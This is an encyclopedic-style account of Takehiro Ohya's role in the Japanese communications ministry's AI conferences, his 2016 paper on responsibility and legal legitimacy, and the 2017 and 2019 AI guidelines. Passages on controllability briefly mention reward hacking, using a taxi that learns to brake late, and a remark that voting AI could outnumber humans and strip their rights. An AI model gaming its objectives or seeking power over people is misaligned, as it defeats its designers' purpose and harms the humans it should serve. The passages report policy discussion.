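# Takehiro Ohya's role in the Japanese communications ministry's AI Network Society conference

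## The ministry's expert conferences and the membership record

Takehiro Ohya (大屋雄裕) is a Japanese legal philosopher and a professor in the Faculty of Law at Keio University. He studies what law is and what it means to hold somebody responsible. Since February 2016 he has sat on expert bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). These bodies wrote two early sets of national guidelines, a draft for AI developers in July 2017 and one for users and service providers in August 2019. Neither carries legal penalties. Ohya also sat on the Cabinet Office's council on AI principles.

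Dozens of other people sat on the ministry's bodies, officials prepared papers for them to discuss, and the ministry published the guidelines as the work of the whole group. It is therefore hard to tell which parts of the guidelines, if any, came from Ohya. The membership lists and attendance records are the firmest evidence that he took part, but they don't show what he argued.

### How the expert conferences work

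Japanese ministries take outside advice through statutory councils (審議会) and informal expert meetings (懇談会 and similar names). A law or ordinance fixes a statutory council's powers and membership requirements. An informal meeting has no such basis and, according to the Ministry of Justice's note on running both kinds of body, *審議会等及び懇談会等行政運営上の会合の運営について*, is only a place where specialists exchange views with the administration. Oda's Hitotsubashi University study of how ministries choose between the two, *アドボカシー・チャネルとしての諮問機関*, found that they were holding fewer statutory councils over time and making heavy use of informal meetings.

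The ministry's *懇談会等行政運営上の会合の開催に関する指針* contains government-wide rules that keep informal meetings from looking like decision-making bodies. A ministry may not call such a meeting a council or a committee, give it a voting procedure, or publish the experts' opinions under a title that suggests a collective verdict.

The AI conferences appear to belong to this informal kind. The ministry's terms of reference of October 2016, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（案）*, cite no statute and describe the conference as a meeting of the director of the ministry's Institute for Information and Communications Policy. The terms of reference for its predecessor, *ＩＣＴインテリジェント化影響評価検討会議 開催要綱（案）*, use the same formula. If the conferences are informal meetings, their reports are advice that the ministry is free to adopt or ignore.

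The director of the institute names the chair, the vice-chair and the senior advisers. Ordinary members appear in an annex to the terms, with no explanation of why the ministry chose them. The chair can set up subcommittees, decide who sits on them, and pick officers (幹事) from the ordinary members to assist him.

The institute's research department acts as secretariat and also contributes to the substance of the discussions. The ministry's *ＩＣＴインテリジェント化影響評価検討会議（ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議） 第１回 議事概要* (2016), the summary minutes of the first meeting in February 2016, shows that officials presented six papers on the kind of society to aim for and on the effects and risks of the technology before any expert gave a presentation. In December 2016 the secretariat wrote the issues paper for the developers' guidelines, the ministry's *「ＡＩ開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けた国際的議論の用に供する素案の作成に関する論点整理* (2016). It had eleven headings,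 from basic definitions to the order of the principles, and officials suggested their own wording to the members for terms such as "developer". A sentence in the final guidelines may therefore come from an official, from a member, or from an official's rewording of a member's comment.

### The 2016 study conference

The first of the bodies Ohya sat on originated in a June 2015 report by an earlier study group, which recommended assessing the effects and risks of increasingly intelligent information technology. The ministry initially called the new body the ＩＣＴインテリジェント化影響評価検討会議, roughly the study conference on assessing the impact of intelligent ICT. At its first meeting, on 2 February 2016, the chair, Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo, proposed a handier name, the Conference on Networking among AIs (ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議). The members accepted it as a nickname, and it became the official title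 at the second meeting. Both names appear in documents from the first weeks and refer to the same conference.

"AI networking" was the ministry's own term. In the ministry's interim report of 15 April 2016, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）*, the conference defined it as building and upgrading information and communications networks that have AI as a component. The members expected it to come in four stages. At first, each AI system helps people on its own. Then the systems connect to one another, so that, for instance, a self-driving car and sensors on utility poles can tell the cars behind about the road surface. In the third stage, the networks extend people's physical and mental abilities, and in the last, people and networks coexist. The ministry later defined the term more plainly as AI systems becoming connected to the internet or other networks, and forming networks with each other or with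 other kinds of system.

Despite its name, the conference in practice dealt with AI in general. It chose to include AI systems that were not connected to a network, on the ground that most of them could be.

The conference also considered what kind of rules should govern AI. It contrasted hard law, such as administrative regulation and criminal penalties, with soft law, such as agreements among stakeholders and standards set by industry forums. It left the division of roles between them for further study. After holding an international forum in March 2017, the ministry reported that the discussion had mainly favoured soft law, which it described as neither regulatory nor binding. Both later sets of guidelines are soft law in this sense.

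The first membership list had 36 names, including Sudo and one senior adviser. Most were academics in fields such as law, economics and computer science. There were also researchers from public institutes and two practising lawyers, but no company executives. Ohya was an ordinary member. Four of the 27 people who attended on 2 February gave presentations. Ohya presented a paper on autonomy and responsibility. The other presenters were the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, the economist Masazumi Wakatabe, and Shuya Hayashi, who spoke on communications and competition policy.

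The conference then split into subcommittees. The ministry's *第１回 法・リスク分科会 議事概要* (2016) records Ohya among the twelve members at the first meeting of the subcommittee on law and risk on 5 February, and its *第１回 社会・人間分科会 議事概要* (2016) records him among the eleven at the first meeting of the subcommittee on society and human beings on 10 February. Only Ohya, Ryota Akasaka, Minao Kukita and Tatsuya Kurosaka attended both meetings, which is a modest sign that Ohya was interested in more than the strictly legal questions.

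It is only a sign, because both subcommittees met in private. The minutes give the titles of the members' presentations, two at each meeting and none by Ohya, but sum up the discussion in one sentence saying that members exchanged views. Under the ministry's 2005 note *懇談会等行政運営上の会合における発言者の氏名について*, officials who keep proper minutes of informal expert meetings should normally name the speakers. They did so for the full conference on 2 February, so some of Ohya's remarks there survive under his name, but anything he said in the subcommittees does not.

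### The AI Network Society conference

The study conference finished its work in June 2016. By then the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, had presented eight draft principles from its interim report to the other G7 countries, which agreed to discuss them internationally. To continue this work, the ministry reorganised the study conference in October 2016 into the ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議, again chaired by Sudo. MIC's *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2022) uses the ministry's English name for the body. Some writers translate 推進 literally and call it the AI Network Society Promotion Conference.

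Its membership differed from its predecessor's. The first list had 31 members, counting Sudo and the vice-chair, and included the presidents or chairmen of seven technology companies, among them NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and the Japanese arms of Microsoft and IBM. Only four members held posts in law faculties or graduate schools of law, including Ohya and his colleague Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo. A year later, the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（改）* also listed officials of two consumer and women's organisations. Ohya's specialism, legal philosophy, was unusual in this group, but one can only infer from a list what a member was in a position to contribute.

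Ohya was an ordinary member of the main conference in October 2016. Eight others were officers, Shiroyama among them, and Ohya was not. Below the main conference, however, he had a higher rank. The conference had two subcommittees, and he sat on both:

| Subcommittee | Task | Ohya's position in October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Development Principles | Work on the draft guidelines for AI developers | Ordinary member, one of 36 |
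| Impact Assessment | Assess the effects and risks of AI networking in each area of society and the economy | Deputy chair, under Shiroyama |

Under the ministry's rules for the Impact Assessment subcommittee, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 影響評価分科会 運営方針（改）*, a deputy chair assists the chair and runs the meeting when the chair is away. The chair of the main conference appoints the deputy, so Sudo evidently thought Ohya fit to run a meeting. The rules have no voting procedure, so the post did not give him a casting vote. Nor does the post connect him to the drafting of the developers' guidelines. The ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会運営方針（案）* assigns that work to the Development Principles subcommittee, where Susumu Hirano was chair and George Shishido his deputy.

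These subcommittees were open to the public by default, unlike those of early 2016, so their minutes are more useful. Ohya attended the first meeting of the Development Principles subcommittee on 8 November 2016 and is one of the named speakers in the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会 第１回 議事概要* (2016).

After the developers' guidelines came out, the ministry replaced that subcommittee with the 環境整備分科会, whose name means roughly "preparing the environment". Hirano and Shishido led it, as they had the previous one. In the October 2017 list, Ohya is an ordinary member of the new subcommittee and still deputy chair of Impact Assessment.

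The AI Governance study group (ＡＩガバナンス検討会), also under Hirano, was to compile the guidelines on AI use, according to the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 運営方針*. The ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, an undated document from about 2020, lists Ohya in the group, again as an ordinary member, the same rank he had in the main conference. By that time the guidelines were out, and the main conference had turned to interviewing companies and consumers about how they used AI.

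### The change of seats in 2025

The ministry publishes dated lists of the main conference's members under that same Japanese title, which means "members of the AI Network Society conference". Ohya is an ordinary member in the lists of 28 June 2023, 6 December 2024 and 7 March 2025. He is missing from the lists of 30 September 2025, 1 November 2025 and 7 August 2026, none of which includes a reason for his absence.

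Ohya stayed beyond nine years, although these lists alone would suggest that he had left. He was an ordinary member of the AI Governance study group in October 2024 and its deputy chair in November 2025. He still held that post in August 2026, according to the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2026).

A personal falling-out seems unlikely from the membership lists. Between March and September 2025 the main conference shrank from 36 members to 25, as fifteen people left and four joined. Ten of the March members had also been on the study group's list the previous October. Of these, only Hirano, vice-chair of one body and chair of the other, kept both seats. The other nine, including Ohya and Shiroyama, left the main conference but stayed in the study group. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor at Keio's law school, moved from the study group to the main conference. The ministry seems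 to have deliberately reduced double memberships without strictly banning them, since four people from the main conference had joined the study group by November.

The move was not obviously a step down. Ohya gave up an ordinary seat in the larger forum and became second in rank on the study group, which now helps maintain the text of the AI Guidelines for Business. The communications and economy ministries jointly published these guidelines in April 2024 to replace three earlier sets. Under the ministry's *「ＡＩによるリスク」の検討ワーキンググループ 開催要綱*, the study group and a panel at the economy ministry together oversee a working group on updating the guidelines' account of the risks of AI.

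## Ohya's 2016 paper on responsibility for AI and the debate it drew

Ohya presented a paper at the study conference's first meeting, on 2 February 2016. It is the fullest statement of his own views in the records of the conference's plenary meetings. The ministry's copy is two pages long and is titled *自律と責任における顕教と密教*, roughly "public and specialists' doctrine in autonomy and responsibility". Both terms come from Buddhism, where kenkyō (顕教) is teaching open to everyone and mikkyō (密教) is teaching reserved for initiates. Ohya uses kenkyō for what citizens believe about legal responsibility and mikkyō for how lawyers actually apply it.

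The paper is an outline for a talk, written in short phrases, arrows and question marks, so any summary in full sentences has to supply some of the connections between its points. Ohya begins with common worries about AI and the law, replies that lawyers dealt with similar problems long ago, and then argues that their solutions could lead the public to lose trust in the law.

Suppose that a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian (this example is not from the paper). The taxi had kept learning from its trips after it left the factory, and it braked too late because of a behavior that none of its engineers had programmed or predicted.

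### The usual worries

A negligent designer is liable for harm they foresaw or should have foreseen. But a self-learning system changes in ways its designer can't predict, so a negligence claim may fail. Ohya considers making the user liable instead, as when a driver remains responsible while the car drives itself, and asks what the AI would then be for. In the taxi case, it may be hard to hold either the engineers or the passenger liable, because the engineers say they could not have foreseen the harm and the passenger was reading in the back seat.

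If none of the designer, the user or the victim is responsible, some people would recognise the machine as a person and hold it responsible. Ohya points out that persons have rights, so a machine might then claim a right to life. He refers to the manga *Ghost in the Shell* (攻殻機動隊), in which an AI applies for asylum.

Criminal punishment looks just as awkward. A prison sentence takes time from someone whose time is limited, and it works on people who can suffer and fear death, so confining the taxi for ten years would accomplish very little. A sentence also expresses blame for a choice, and it is unclear whether a machine chooses anything in the relevant sense.

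### How the law already copes

Ohya answers that modern law no longer depends on the idea of a person behind these worries. Companies have no soul, yet they own property, make contracts and owe damages, because the law treats them as persons. Ohya suggests that lawmakers could give a machine legal personality on the same policy grounds. For example, a statute could make the taxi's driving system liable in its own name without anyone having to decide whether it was conscious, and a compulsory fund could pay the pedestrian's family.

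Ohya gives a more extreme example in *AGI と社会と人類と*, a later article in the ministry's journal. Under Japan's Civil Code, when somebody dies and it is unclear whether there are any heirs, the estate automatically becomes a legal person, although it consists only of property. If an heir turns up, the law treats that legal person as never having existed. Ohya calls this instrumental personhood, which the law grants because it is useful. He contrasts it with essential personhood, the idea that a being must count as a person because of its own characteristics, such as the ability to feel pain. He thinks instrumental personhood could be extended even to present-day AI. The distinction also makes the worry about a machine's right to life much weaker, since a machine that is a person only for convenience needs only the rights that serve that purpose.

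The comparison with companies touches on an old dispute about what legal persons are. Under the fiction theory, associated with the German jurist Savigny, the law creates them. Under the real-entity theory, associated with Gierke, groups exist in their own right and the law recognises them. Ohya defends the fiction theory, and the legal philosopher Kaoru Andō defends the real-entity theory. They debated the question in 2015 in the journal *法学教室*, under the title "団体が、そして団体のみが" ("Groups, and groups alone"), and the exchange also appears in their book *法哲学と法哲学の対話* (2017). Andō argues that groups exist and can't be reduced to their members. He also claims that only groups exist, because an individual human being is also a group. Ohya replies that personality is a fiction.

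Andō and Ohya agree that a human being and a company don't differ in kind, and this is the point that matters for the 2016 paper. Andō thinks both are real in the same way, while Ohya thinks the law posits the legal personality of both. On either view, a legal person doesn't need a human body or mind, so lacking them doesn't rule a machine out.

On Ohya's theory, the law simply posits personality, so a legislature can posit it for a taxi. Someone who agreed with Andō could still ask whether the taxi's software, sensors and network connections make up one thing of the right sort. Ohya doesn't discuss this difference in the paper.

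Many Japanese civil lawyers have lost interest in the dispute. Tarō Suizu, who commented on the exchange in the book, explained why in a passage that Ohya later quoted. He wrote that a legal person normally has some social body behind it, and only the law can give that body legal personality, so the two theories describe different sides of the same thing. Motonobu Gotō objects to declaring the debate over, and in *続・法人学説の再定位* (2020) he goes back to Savigny and Gierke to reopen it.

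Ohya observes that the law of negligence has become more objective. Negligence depends on what a person could have known or should have expected, whatever he actually had in mind. Ohya adds that cognitive science has cast doubt on the idea that people perceive, then judge, then act. He therefore treats negligence as a condition in a rule for deciding, after the event, who bears a loss. Such a rule can apply to something with no inner life. In the taxi case, a court would ask whether a careful manufacturer should have expected a learning system to pick up dangerous habits and should have tested for them.

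This only partly addresses the worry about unforeseeable harm, because the objective test also clears the manufacturer if even a careful one could not have expected the habit. Strict liability, which requires no negligence, is the better answer, and Ohya's example is Japan's law on compensation for nuclear damage. Under a similar rule for driverless taxis, the operator would pay the family even if nobody had been careless.

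Ohya's account of punishment is less secure. He describes a shift from retribution, which blames an autonomous person for a decision, to education, which protects society by managing the risk of further harm. He notes that "education" in this sense need not improve anyone, since even the death penalty can count as a way of isolating the offender. He includes companies in this account, saying that the law at first punished them for what other people had done and later accepted that a company could itself act and commit a crime. Ohya ends by asking whether the law on harm done by AI could centre on fines, as a way of spreading the cost through society.

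Criminal lawyers would dispute the supposed shift. In the 2017 book by Ohya and Andō, the criminal law scholar Takuma Satō comments that the school that based punishment on the offender's dangerousness is generally thought to have lost the argument. Ohya himself explains in the book that the problem with this view is that if punishment is only a defence against dangerous people, it need not be proportionate to what they did, or even wait until they do something. In *人工知能の罪*, Hideaki Satō reports a related objection about AI, that erasing the program of a car that has killed somebody may remove a danger but is not a punishment, because it is purely preventive and involves no blame.

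The suggestion of fines can still be defended against these objections, because courts fine companies without settling what punishment is for. But a fine on the taxi's operator would be hard to distinguish from a charge for causing accidents. Ohya seems less confident about applying criminal law in his later article. He writes that criminal law relies on the fact that people can be hurt and have limited lifespans, and he leaves open what sanction could apply to a highly autonomous AI with neither weakness.

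### The problem of legitimacy

Ohya thinks that even if lawyers can deal with the taxi case, the real problem is legitimacy, that is, whether people accept the law as deserving their obedience.

According to public doctrine, an autonomous person makes a choice and answers for it. This person has a body with obvious boundaries, and can bow his head in apology or, in the older image, cut open his belly. Companies have never fully departed from this model, because they have so far always acted through the body of a particular human, which Ohya compares to a spirit possessing a person. Even so, people are often unwilling to accept that only the organisation is responsible. They want an individual to apologise, and some seek damages from public officials personally.

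With AI, there may no longer be a human body in the middle. If a self-driving taxi brakes late and kills someone, its operator might pay the family in full and also pay a fine, and a lawyer would consider the case closed. The company's president could bow in apology at a press conference, but no human made the decision to brake late. The family may feel that nobody has answered for the death, and other people may realise that the law on responsibility never worked quite as they had believed.

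Ohya fears that people will lose trust in the law once they notice this gap, because a legal system works only if the people under it generally accept it. He quotes the American legal scholar Brian Tamanaha, who writes that respect for law and judges doesn't take root in developing countries if people find the law obscure or foreign, or believe that it burdens one group to please another. Ohya suggests that people can accept results they couldn't be sure were right when they govern themselves. He ends by raising the possibility of a new Luddite movement, named after the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century.

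The gap Ohya describes between ordinary people and specialists is plausible, but he offers little evidence that exposing it would do much damage. Hideaki Satō cites a remark that ordinary people would find the question of punishing an AI outlandish, which fits with such a gap. But Ohya's own examples, the demand for apologies and the claims against officials, suggest that people have long disliked parts of the specialists' doctrine without giving up on the law. Tamanaha was also writing about places where respect for the law had yet to form, and that respect may be sturdier where it already exists.

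### The discussion on 2 February

Three members took up Ohya's points in the discussion, according to the ministry's minutes. Hirano, whom Sudo had named as his deputy earlier in the meeting, agreed with Ohya and used an example from product liability law to discuss social acceptance. Hirano said that cars kill people every day, yet nobody classifies cars in general as defective, apparently because society has unconsciously decided that their convenience outweighs the danger. New products get no such allowance, and in earlier government discussions of service robots, from 2005 onwards, people had feared that a single accident could turn the public against the whole category. On this view, the first death caused by a driverless taxi could matter more than thousands caused by ordinary cars, whatever the rules on compensation.

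A member named Yamamoto asked who should make the choices between values that AI will require of society, and how those choices could gain democratic legitimacy. This was almost certainly Tatsuhiko Yamamoto of Keio's law school, since the remarks concern the constitution, though the economist Isamu Yamamoto also attended. He argued that the constitution puts some values beyond choice, but states them so abstractly that democratic debate still has to work out what they mean. He put his question to the AI researcher Matsuo, who thought that manga and anime about the future might gradually produce a consensus. The minutes record no answer from Ohya.

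Shinya Fukamachi, a professor at Rikkyo University's law school, engaged most closely with the paper. Judging by Fukamachi's comments, Ohya warned in his talk, though not in the handout, that the more legal scholars and judges discuss such matters behind closed doors, the more esoteric their doctrine becomes and the further they drift from ordinary people. Fukamachi agreed that specialists could settle each case sensibly and still lose the public's trust over time.

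Fukamachi saw two ways to close the gap. Specialists could turn their doctrine into public doctrine, or citizens could become more familiar with the specialists' doctrine. He thought Japan's lay judge system, in which citizens sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials, was in the spirit of the second approach. He asked Ohya how to reconcile the two doctrines.

Ohya replied that, in principle, only two-way communication could do it. He said the authority experts once had would be hard to restore today, so specialists need to teach, and the public needs a way to tell them when they have become self-righteous. He said the same applied to science and technology.

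This answers part of the question. Ohya accepted the idea of familiarising citizens with the specialists' doctrine and added a way for citizens to correct the specialists, which Fukamachi had not proposed. But Fukamachi had asked how to familiarise citizens with the doctrine, and had offered lay judges as an example. In the minutes, which are only a digest, Ohya neither comments on lay judges nor names another institution. He also doesn't say what should happen when citizens understand the doctrine and still reject it, as the pedestrian's family might if they followed the reasoning on strict liability but still wanted somebody to apologise.

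Nobody raised the further problem that, if trust falls when people discover the gap, teaching them the specialists' doctrine could itself cause some of that loss. Ohya would probably have to say that people take the discovery better when they hear it early and have a say in the rules, which would fit his remark about self-government.

### Ohya's remarks at the later plenary meetings

Ohya attended the next four plenary meetings and spoke at three of them, but in his recorded remarks he did not return to the two doctrines or to liability for harm. He may have discussed them in the closed subcommittees. He discussed the distribution of authority and responsibility again in a 2018 talk outside the conference.

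According to the ministry's minutes, Ohya said on 17 March that if AI systems eventually develop advanced powers of judgement, people may argue that they are entitled to vote on the same grounds as any intelligent being. If every machine had a vote, he said, AI could become the majority and take away human rights. He mentioned the view that designers should therefore make AI controllable and build in an emergency brake. The minutes record this as a view that exists, so he may not have been endorsing it. He agreed with Shishido that Christian countries would find the subject troubling. Shishido had just argued that an AI superior to humans would threaten the belief that humans are made in God's image.

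In his later article, Ohya complicates the voting problem by suggesting that networked machines that share everything may be a single individual. One vote for the whole network would give it almost no influence, while one vote per terminal could let it outvote humanity. He asks whether any system could avoid both results but doesn't propose one.

Ohya's other point on 17 March concerned privacy. The secretariat's paper used a broad concept of privacy that covered private life, personal data and biological information such as data from the brain. Ohya warned that letting people opt out of everything this concept covered could seriously harm the use of technology and the public interest. He asked the secretariat to present the task as finding ways to protect privacy without obstructing such use. Kaori Ishii, a member from the University of Tsukuba, saw his point but thought the existing text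 was well organised, and suggested adding a note about avoiding excessive restrictions.

On 12 April the members discussed the draft interim report, which set out the eight draft principles for AI development. Ohya attended, but the minutes attribute no remarks to him.

Two meetings in June dealt with the final report. On 6 June the members considered indicators for judging how society was changing. Ohya advised against a set where higher numbers were always better, and preferred to include conflicting measures and watch how they moved. He also complained that a section on human beings in the future society mixed predictions, hopes and fears, and asked for them to be separated. Another member, Harumichi Yuasa, brought up responsibility. He said that the constitutional concept of responsibility could change greatly once AI supported human judgement, and wanted the report to cover the risks.

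On 15 June, as members reviewed the draft of the full report, Ohya asked for a clearer distinction between normalization and enhancement. Normalization means using AI and robots to help older and disabled people take part in ordinary life, which he thought few people would oppose. Enhancement extends the abilities of healthy people and is more contentious. He admitted that the line between them is hard to draw, but wanted the report to state that accepting normalization doesn't settle whether enhancement is acceptable. Shishido asked for the chapter to be reorganised with this in mind, and the secretariat agreed to work on the structure.

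## The guidelines of 2017 and 2019 and his recorded part in them

Both sets of guidelines grew out of the eight draft principles that Takaichi handed to the other G7 ministers at Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016.

### From eight principles to nine

The eight principles, each a single sentence, covered transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. In the ministry's interim report, three of them used the verb "ensure" (確保) to require that AI networks be explainable and verifiable, that humans be able to control them, and that they be robust and reliable. The conference wanted the principles to become an international reference, like the privacy and security guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

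On 28 December 2016 the secretariat published a long list of issues for public comment by 31 January. The ministry's January 2017 copy of the list is the most useful document for tracing individual influence, because it prints members' remarks, labelled with the speaker and meeting, next to the secretariat's proposals on the same subject.

The secretariat proposed a ninth principle, collaboration, under which AI systems from different makers should be able to connect and work together. Hirano and Hayashi had both asked for something similar that autumn. The secretariat leaned towards putting it first to show that the guidelines were about networks, though it conceded that interoperability is not a problem unique to AI. Some members thought the order mattered. Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio, said the order sent a message, and the lawyer Masahiro Kobayashi pointed out that Europeans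 stress ethics.

The ministry's summary of the issues also describes ways the secretariat considered to give non-binding principles some force. Governments could attach conditions based on the principles to public procurement and research grants. An outside body could certify AI systems whose developers volunteered, and users of certified systems could then face less legal liability. In the driverless taxi case, an operator that had bought certified driving software might owe the pedestrian's family less, and the software's developer or the service provider would take on a suitable share instead.

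The conference softened the text after the consultation. According to the ministry's later draft of the 2017 report, it made clear that the guidelines were points for developers to bear in mind and explain to users, not standards to meet, and that they should not hinder any particular technology. A second consultation, from 14 June to 7 July 2017, led to only small changes in the guidelines. The National Diet Library's catalogue gives 28 July as the publication date.

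The report kept little of the plans for securing compliance with the principles. Its summary of what governments should do includes promoting dialogue and supporting developers and research, but not procurement conditions, certification or reduced liability.

### What the Development Guidelines expect of developers

The nine principles of July 2017 are the original eight plus collaboration. They all address developers, meaning anyone who researches or develops AI systems, including a company that offers its own system as an online service, and they apply to any AI system that can connect to a network. Work inside a closed laboratory or a secure test environment is exempt, partly out of respect for academic freedom.

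Developers now had only to "pay attention to" controllability and transparency, rather than "ensure" them as in the Takamatsu wording. The AI Network Society conference's outline, *報告書2017（案）* (2017), briefly explains each principle, and under most of these explanations developers are expected only to make an effort, within what is reasonable or possible for the technology.

Under the **controllability** principle, developers should try to check in advance that people can control the system. They should do this through verification, which tests formal consistency, and validation, which tests whether the system is fit for its purpose. Developers should also consider whether humans, or another AI they can trust, could supervise the system effectively and step in. In December the secretariat had given stopping, disconnecting and repairing a system as examples of stepping in. It had also singled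 out reward hacking, where a system formally meets its goal but defeats the designer's purpose. For instance, a taxi rewarded for short journeys might learn to brake late.

**Transparency.** Developers should pay attention to whether people can check a system's inputs and outputs and explain its results. For the taxi, this could mean a log of sensor readings and braking commands, and an explanation of why it braked when it did. The principle doesn't require developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and it allows for trade secrets and privacy.

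**Accountability.** The Japanese text uses the English loanword (アカウンタビリティ), and the duty is mainly to explain. Developers should try to inform users about the technical characteristics of their systems, listen to the people affected, and share information with companies that use the systems to provide services. The principle doesn't settle who pays for an accident, and the conference left the distribution of responsibility for later study.

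**Human dignity and autonomy.** Under the principle of ethics, whose wording is unchanged from 2016, developers are to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The explanation adds that they should try to prevent unfair discrimination resulting from prejudice in training data, and should take care that AI systems do not unduly damage the value of humanity, with international human rights and humanitarian law as a guide.

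### The objection from Preferred Networks

The main objection to the Development Guidelines was that "AI" is too vague a term to base even light regulation on. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo deep-learning company with a seat on the conference, made this objection most clearly, though its best statement of it came after the guidelines were published.

Its strategy chief, Hiroshi Maruyama, raised narrower points in 2016. At the Development Principles subcommittee, he warned that strict transparency requirements could hold back AI development. He suggested asking for "reasonable transparency" because nobody can fully follow the judgements of a deep-learning system. On 15 December, standing in for the company's regular member at the plenary meeting, he argued that developers should bear only limited responsibility because a machine-learning system changes with the way people use it. The ministry's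 minutes show that Katsunori Tanizaki, a banker on the conference, resisted sparing developers by shifting responsibility to users.

Neither the company nor Maruyama appears in the membership lists of June 2017, so the company had lost its seats before the guidelines came out. The lists contain no reason for this, so it is unclear whether the company resigned in protest.

Preferred Networks (2018) set out the wider objection on 7 May 2018 in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見*, a comment on the government's separate work on AI principles. It distinguished three things that people call AI: a hypothetical general intelligence, information systems at large, and systems built with statistical machine learning. It put the ministry's 2017 definition in the second group. The definition covers software that changes its own output or program in use by learning from data, information or knowledge. The company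 argued that this would include shopping sites that adapt to their customers and the program that turns typed Japanese syllables into characters, because that program reorders its suggestions according to the user's earlier choices. If the ministry meant information systems in general, the company argued, it should have said so. The company feared that people would apply conclusions about one kind of system to another, and so lose benefits or overlook real risks.

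The ministry had already answered comments of this sort in its 2017 report. It focused on learning because a system that keeps changing, unlike older information technology, can create risks that its developers find hard to foresee and contain. It did not want to limit the definition to one technique because the field was changing quickly and unpredictably. Some members and outside commenters had wanted the definition to cover only AI with human-like autonomy, and others only specialised systems. Most of the conference preferred a definition that could include general AI if it were developed, but a minority thought this was unnecessary and might constrain research.

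The ministry answered the complaint about burdens by saying that the guidelines are not binding and that developers can respond in whatever way suits their technology. This is a fair answer as long as the guidelines stay voluntary, but it would have been much weaker if the ideas about procurement and certification had been kept. It doesn't address the complaint about vagueness. A character-conversion program and a self-driving taxi both learn from use, but they have very different risks, and the definition doesn't help developers judge how much care each one needs.

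Preferred Networks did not object to soft law as such. In *AIの法制度について*, its slides for a Cabinet Office meeting in September 2024, the company said the appropriate framework was soft law, chiefly the later AI Guidelines for Business.

### The Utilization Guidelines

AI systems can keep learning after their developers hand them over, so the conference planned from the start to write a second set of guidelines, for users. It published ten draft principles in *報告書2018* on 17 July 2018, and the final Utilization Guidelines of August 2019 kept the same ten headings.

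"User" here includes AI service providers, which offer AI services to others as a business; business users, such as a firm that screens job applicants with AI; and consumers. The draft also addresses data providers, which supply data for other people's systems to learn from. The table compares the two sets of principles, with the addressees from the 2018 draft.

| Development Guidelines, 2017 (developers) | Utilization Guidelines, 2019 | Addressees of the utilization principle |
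|---|---|---|
| – | Proper utilization | All users |
| – | Proper learning (quality of data) | All users, data providers |
| Collaboration | Collaboration | Service providers, business users, data providers; all users as regards risks from networking |
| Transparency | Transparency | Service providers, business users |
| Controllability | – | – |
| Safety | Safety | All users |
| Security | Security | All users, data providers |
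| Privacy | Privacy | All users, data providers |
| Ethics | Human dignity and individual autonomy | All users |
| – | Fairness | Service providers, business users, data providers |
| User assistance | – | – |
| Accountability | Accountability | Service providers, business users |

Controllability no longer has its own heading. The nearest substitute is proper utilization, under which users and AI systems should have a suitable division of roles. The conference linked this principle to the question of when a human should take part in a decision. It also suggested that users should learn what a system is suitable for before they use it, and check from time to time that they are still using it properly. Under the safety principle, users in fields such as medicine and driving would inspect, repair and update their systems as necessary. The taxi operator therefore has duties of maintenance and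 judgement, since it can't redesign the software.

The draft made transparency more practical by suggesting that service providers and business users keep records of inputs and outputs. For self-driving cars, they would keep enough records to find the cause of an accident and prevent another. The draft also moved accountability along the supply chain, so that the company operating a system owes an explanation to consumers and others affected by its use, in proportion to the system's nature and purpose.

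The principle of ethics became two principles. One was fairness, aimed at discrimination by race, creed or sex, and the other was human dignity and individual autonomy. The conference was unsure how far the second principle should go, and asked whether it was reasonable to expect users to guard against an AI that manipulates their decisions or feelings, or against relying on AI too much.

The ministry meant both texts for international discussion. Hirano and Tatsuya Kurosaka presented the work on the developers' guidelines at an OECD forum in Paris on 17 November 2016. Hirano told the conference in December that most of the questions at the forum concerned transparency and ethics. Declarations from the G7 ministers' meetings of September 2017 and March 2018 mention the draft Development Guidelines. In May 2018 the OECD's members agreed to start work in 2019 on a formal recommendation on AI.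 The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them in June, under Japan's presidency.

Transparency, safety, security and accountability appear in both the OECD's principles and the ministry's. The ministry helped to put the subject on the OECD's agenda, but several other bodies were writing similar lists at the time, so the overlap can't show whose wording the OECD used. The OECD's principles also came out three months before the Utilization Guidelines, so they may have influenced the guidelines rather than the reverse.

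### Ohya's remarks from October to December 2016

The January 2017 paper attributes four main remarks to Ohya, from three meetings.

At the first plenary meeting, on 31 October 2016, Ohya responded to Koichi Hori, an engineer at the University of Tokyo. Hori had argued for a free market in which good AI survives because people choose it, and in which following the guidelines pays. Ohya agreed that this would be desirable, but warned that people's choices could harm minorities and violate human rights. He wanted to distinguish interests that society may trade off against one another from those, like human rights, that it should not.

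The secretariat took this up almost word for word. Its proposals on using the market include a recommendation that governments consider legislation for matters in the principles that people should not trade off, "such as human rights". The recommendation uses the same unusual loanword, バーター (barter), and is the clearest trace of Ohya in the drafting papers. The summary of the final guidelines omits this recommendation and refers instead to a proper balance between benefits and risks.

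He made two more remarks on 8 November, at the first meeting of the Development Principles subcommittee. In one, on the grounds for regulation, Ohya thought it too narrow to regulate only what causes harm, but said that nothing would be possible if every kind of discomfort counted. He suggested considering how long the discomfort lasts and whether people can avoid it. By these tests, a delivery drone that buzzes past once would matter less than one that hovers outside a bedroom every night (the example is not his). None of the secretariat's proposals uses these tests.

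In his other remark, Ohya said that neither people nor AI can easily make decisions by following ethical principles fixed in advance, and that demanding from AI what humans can't do would hinder its development. In his view, the purpose of having principles was to prevent a liability gap, in which someone is harmed and nobody is responsible. In the medium to long term, he wanted to work out how to distribute responsibility in some kind of experimental setting.

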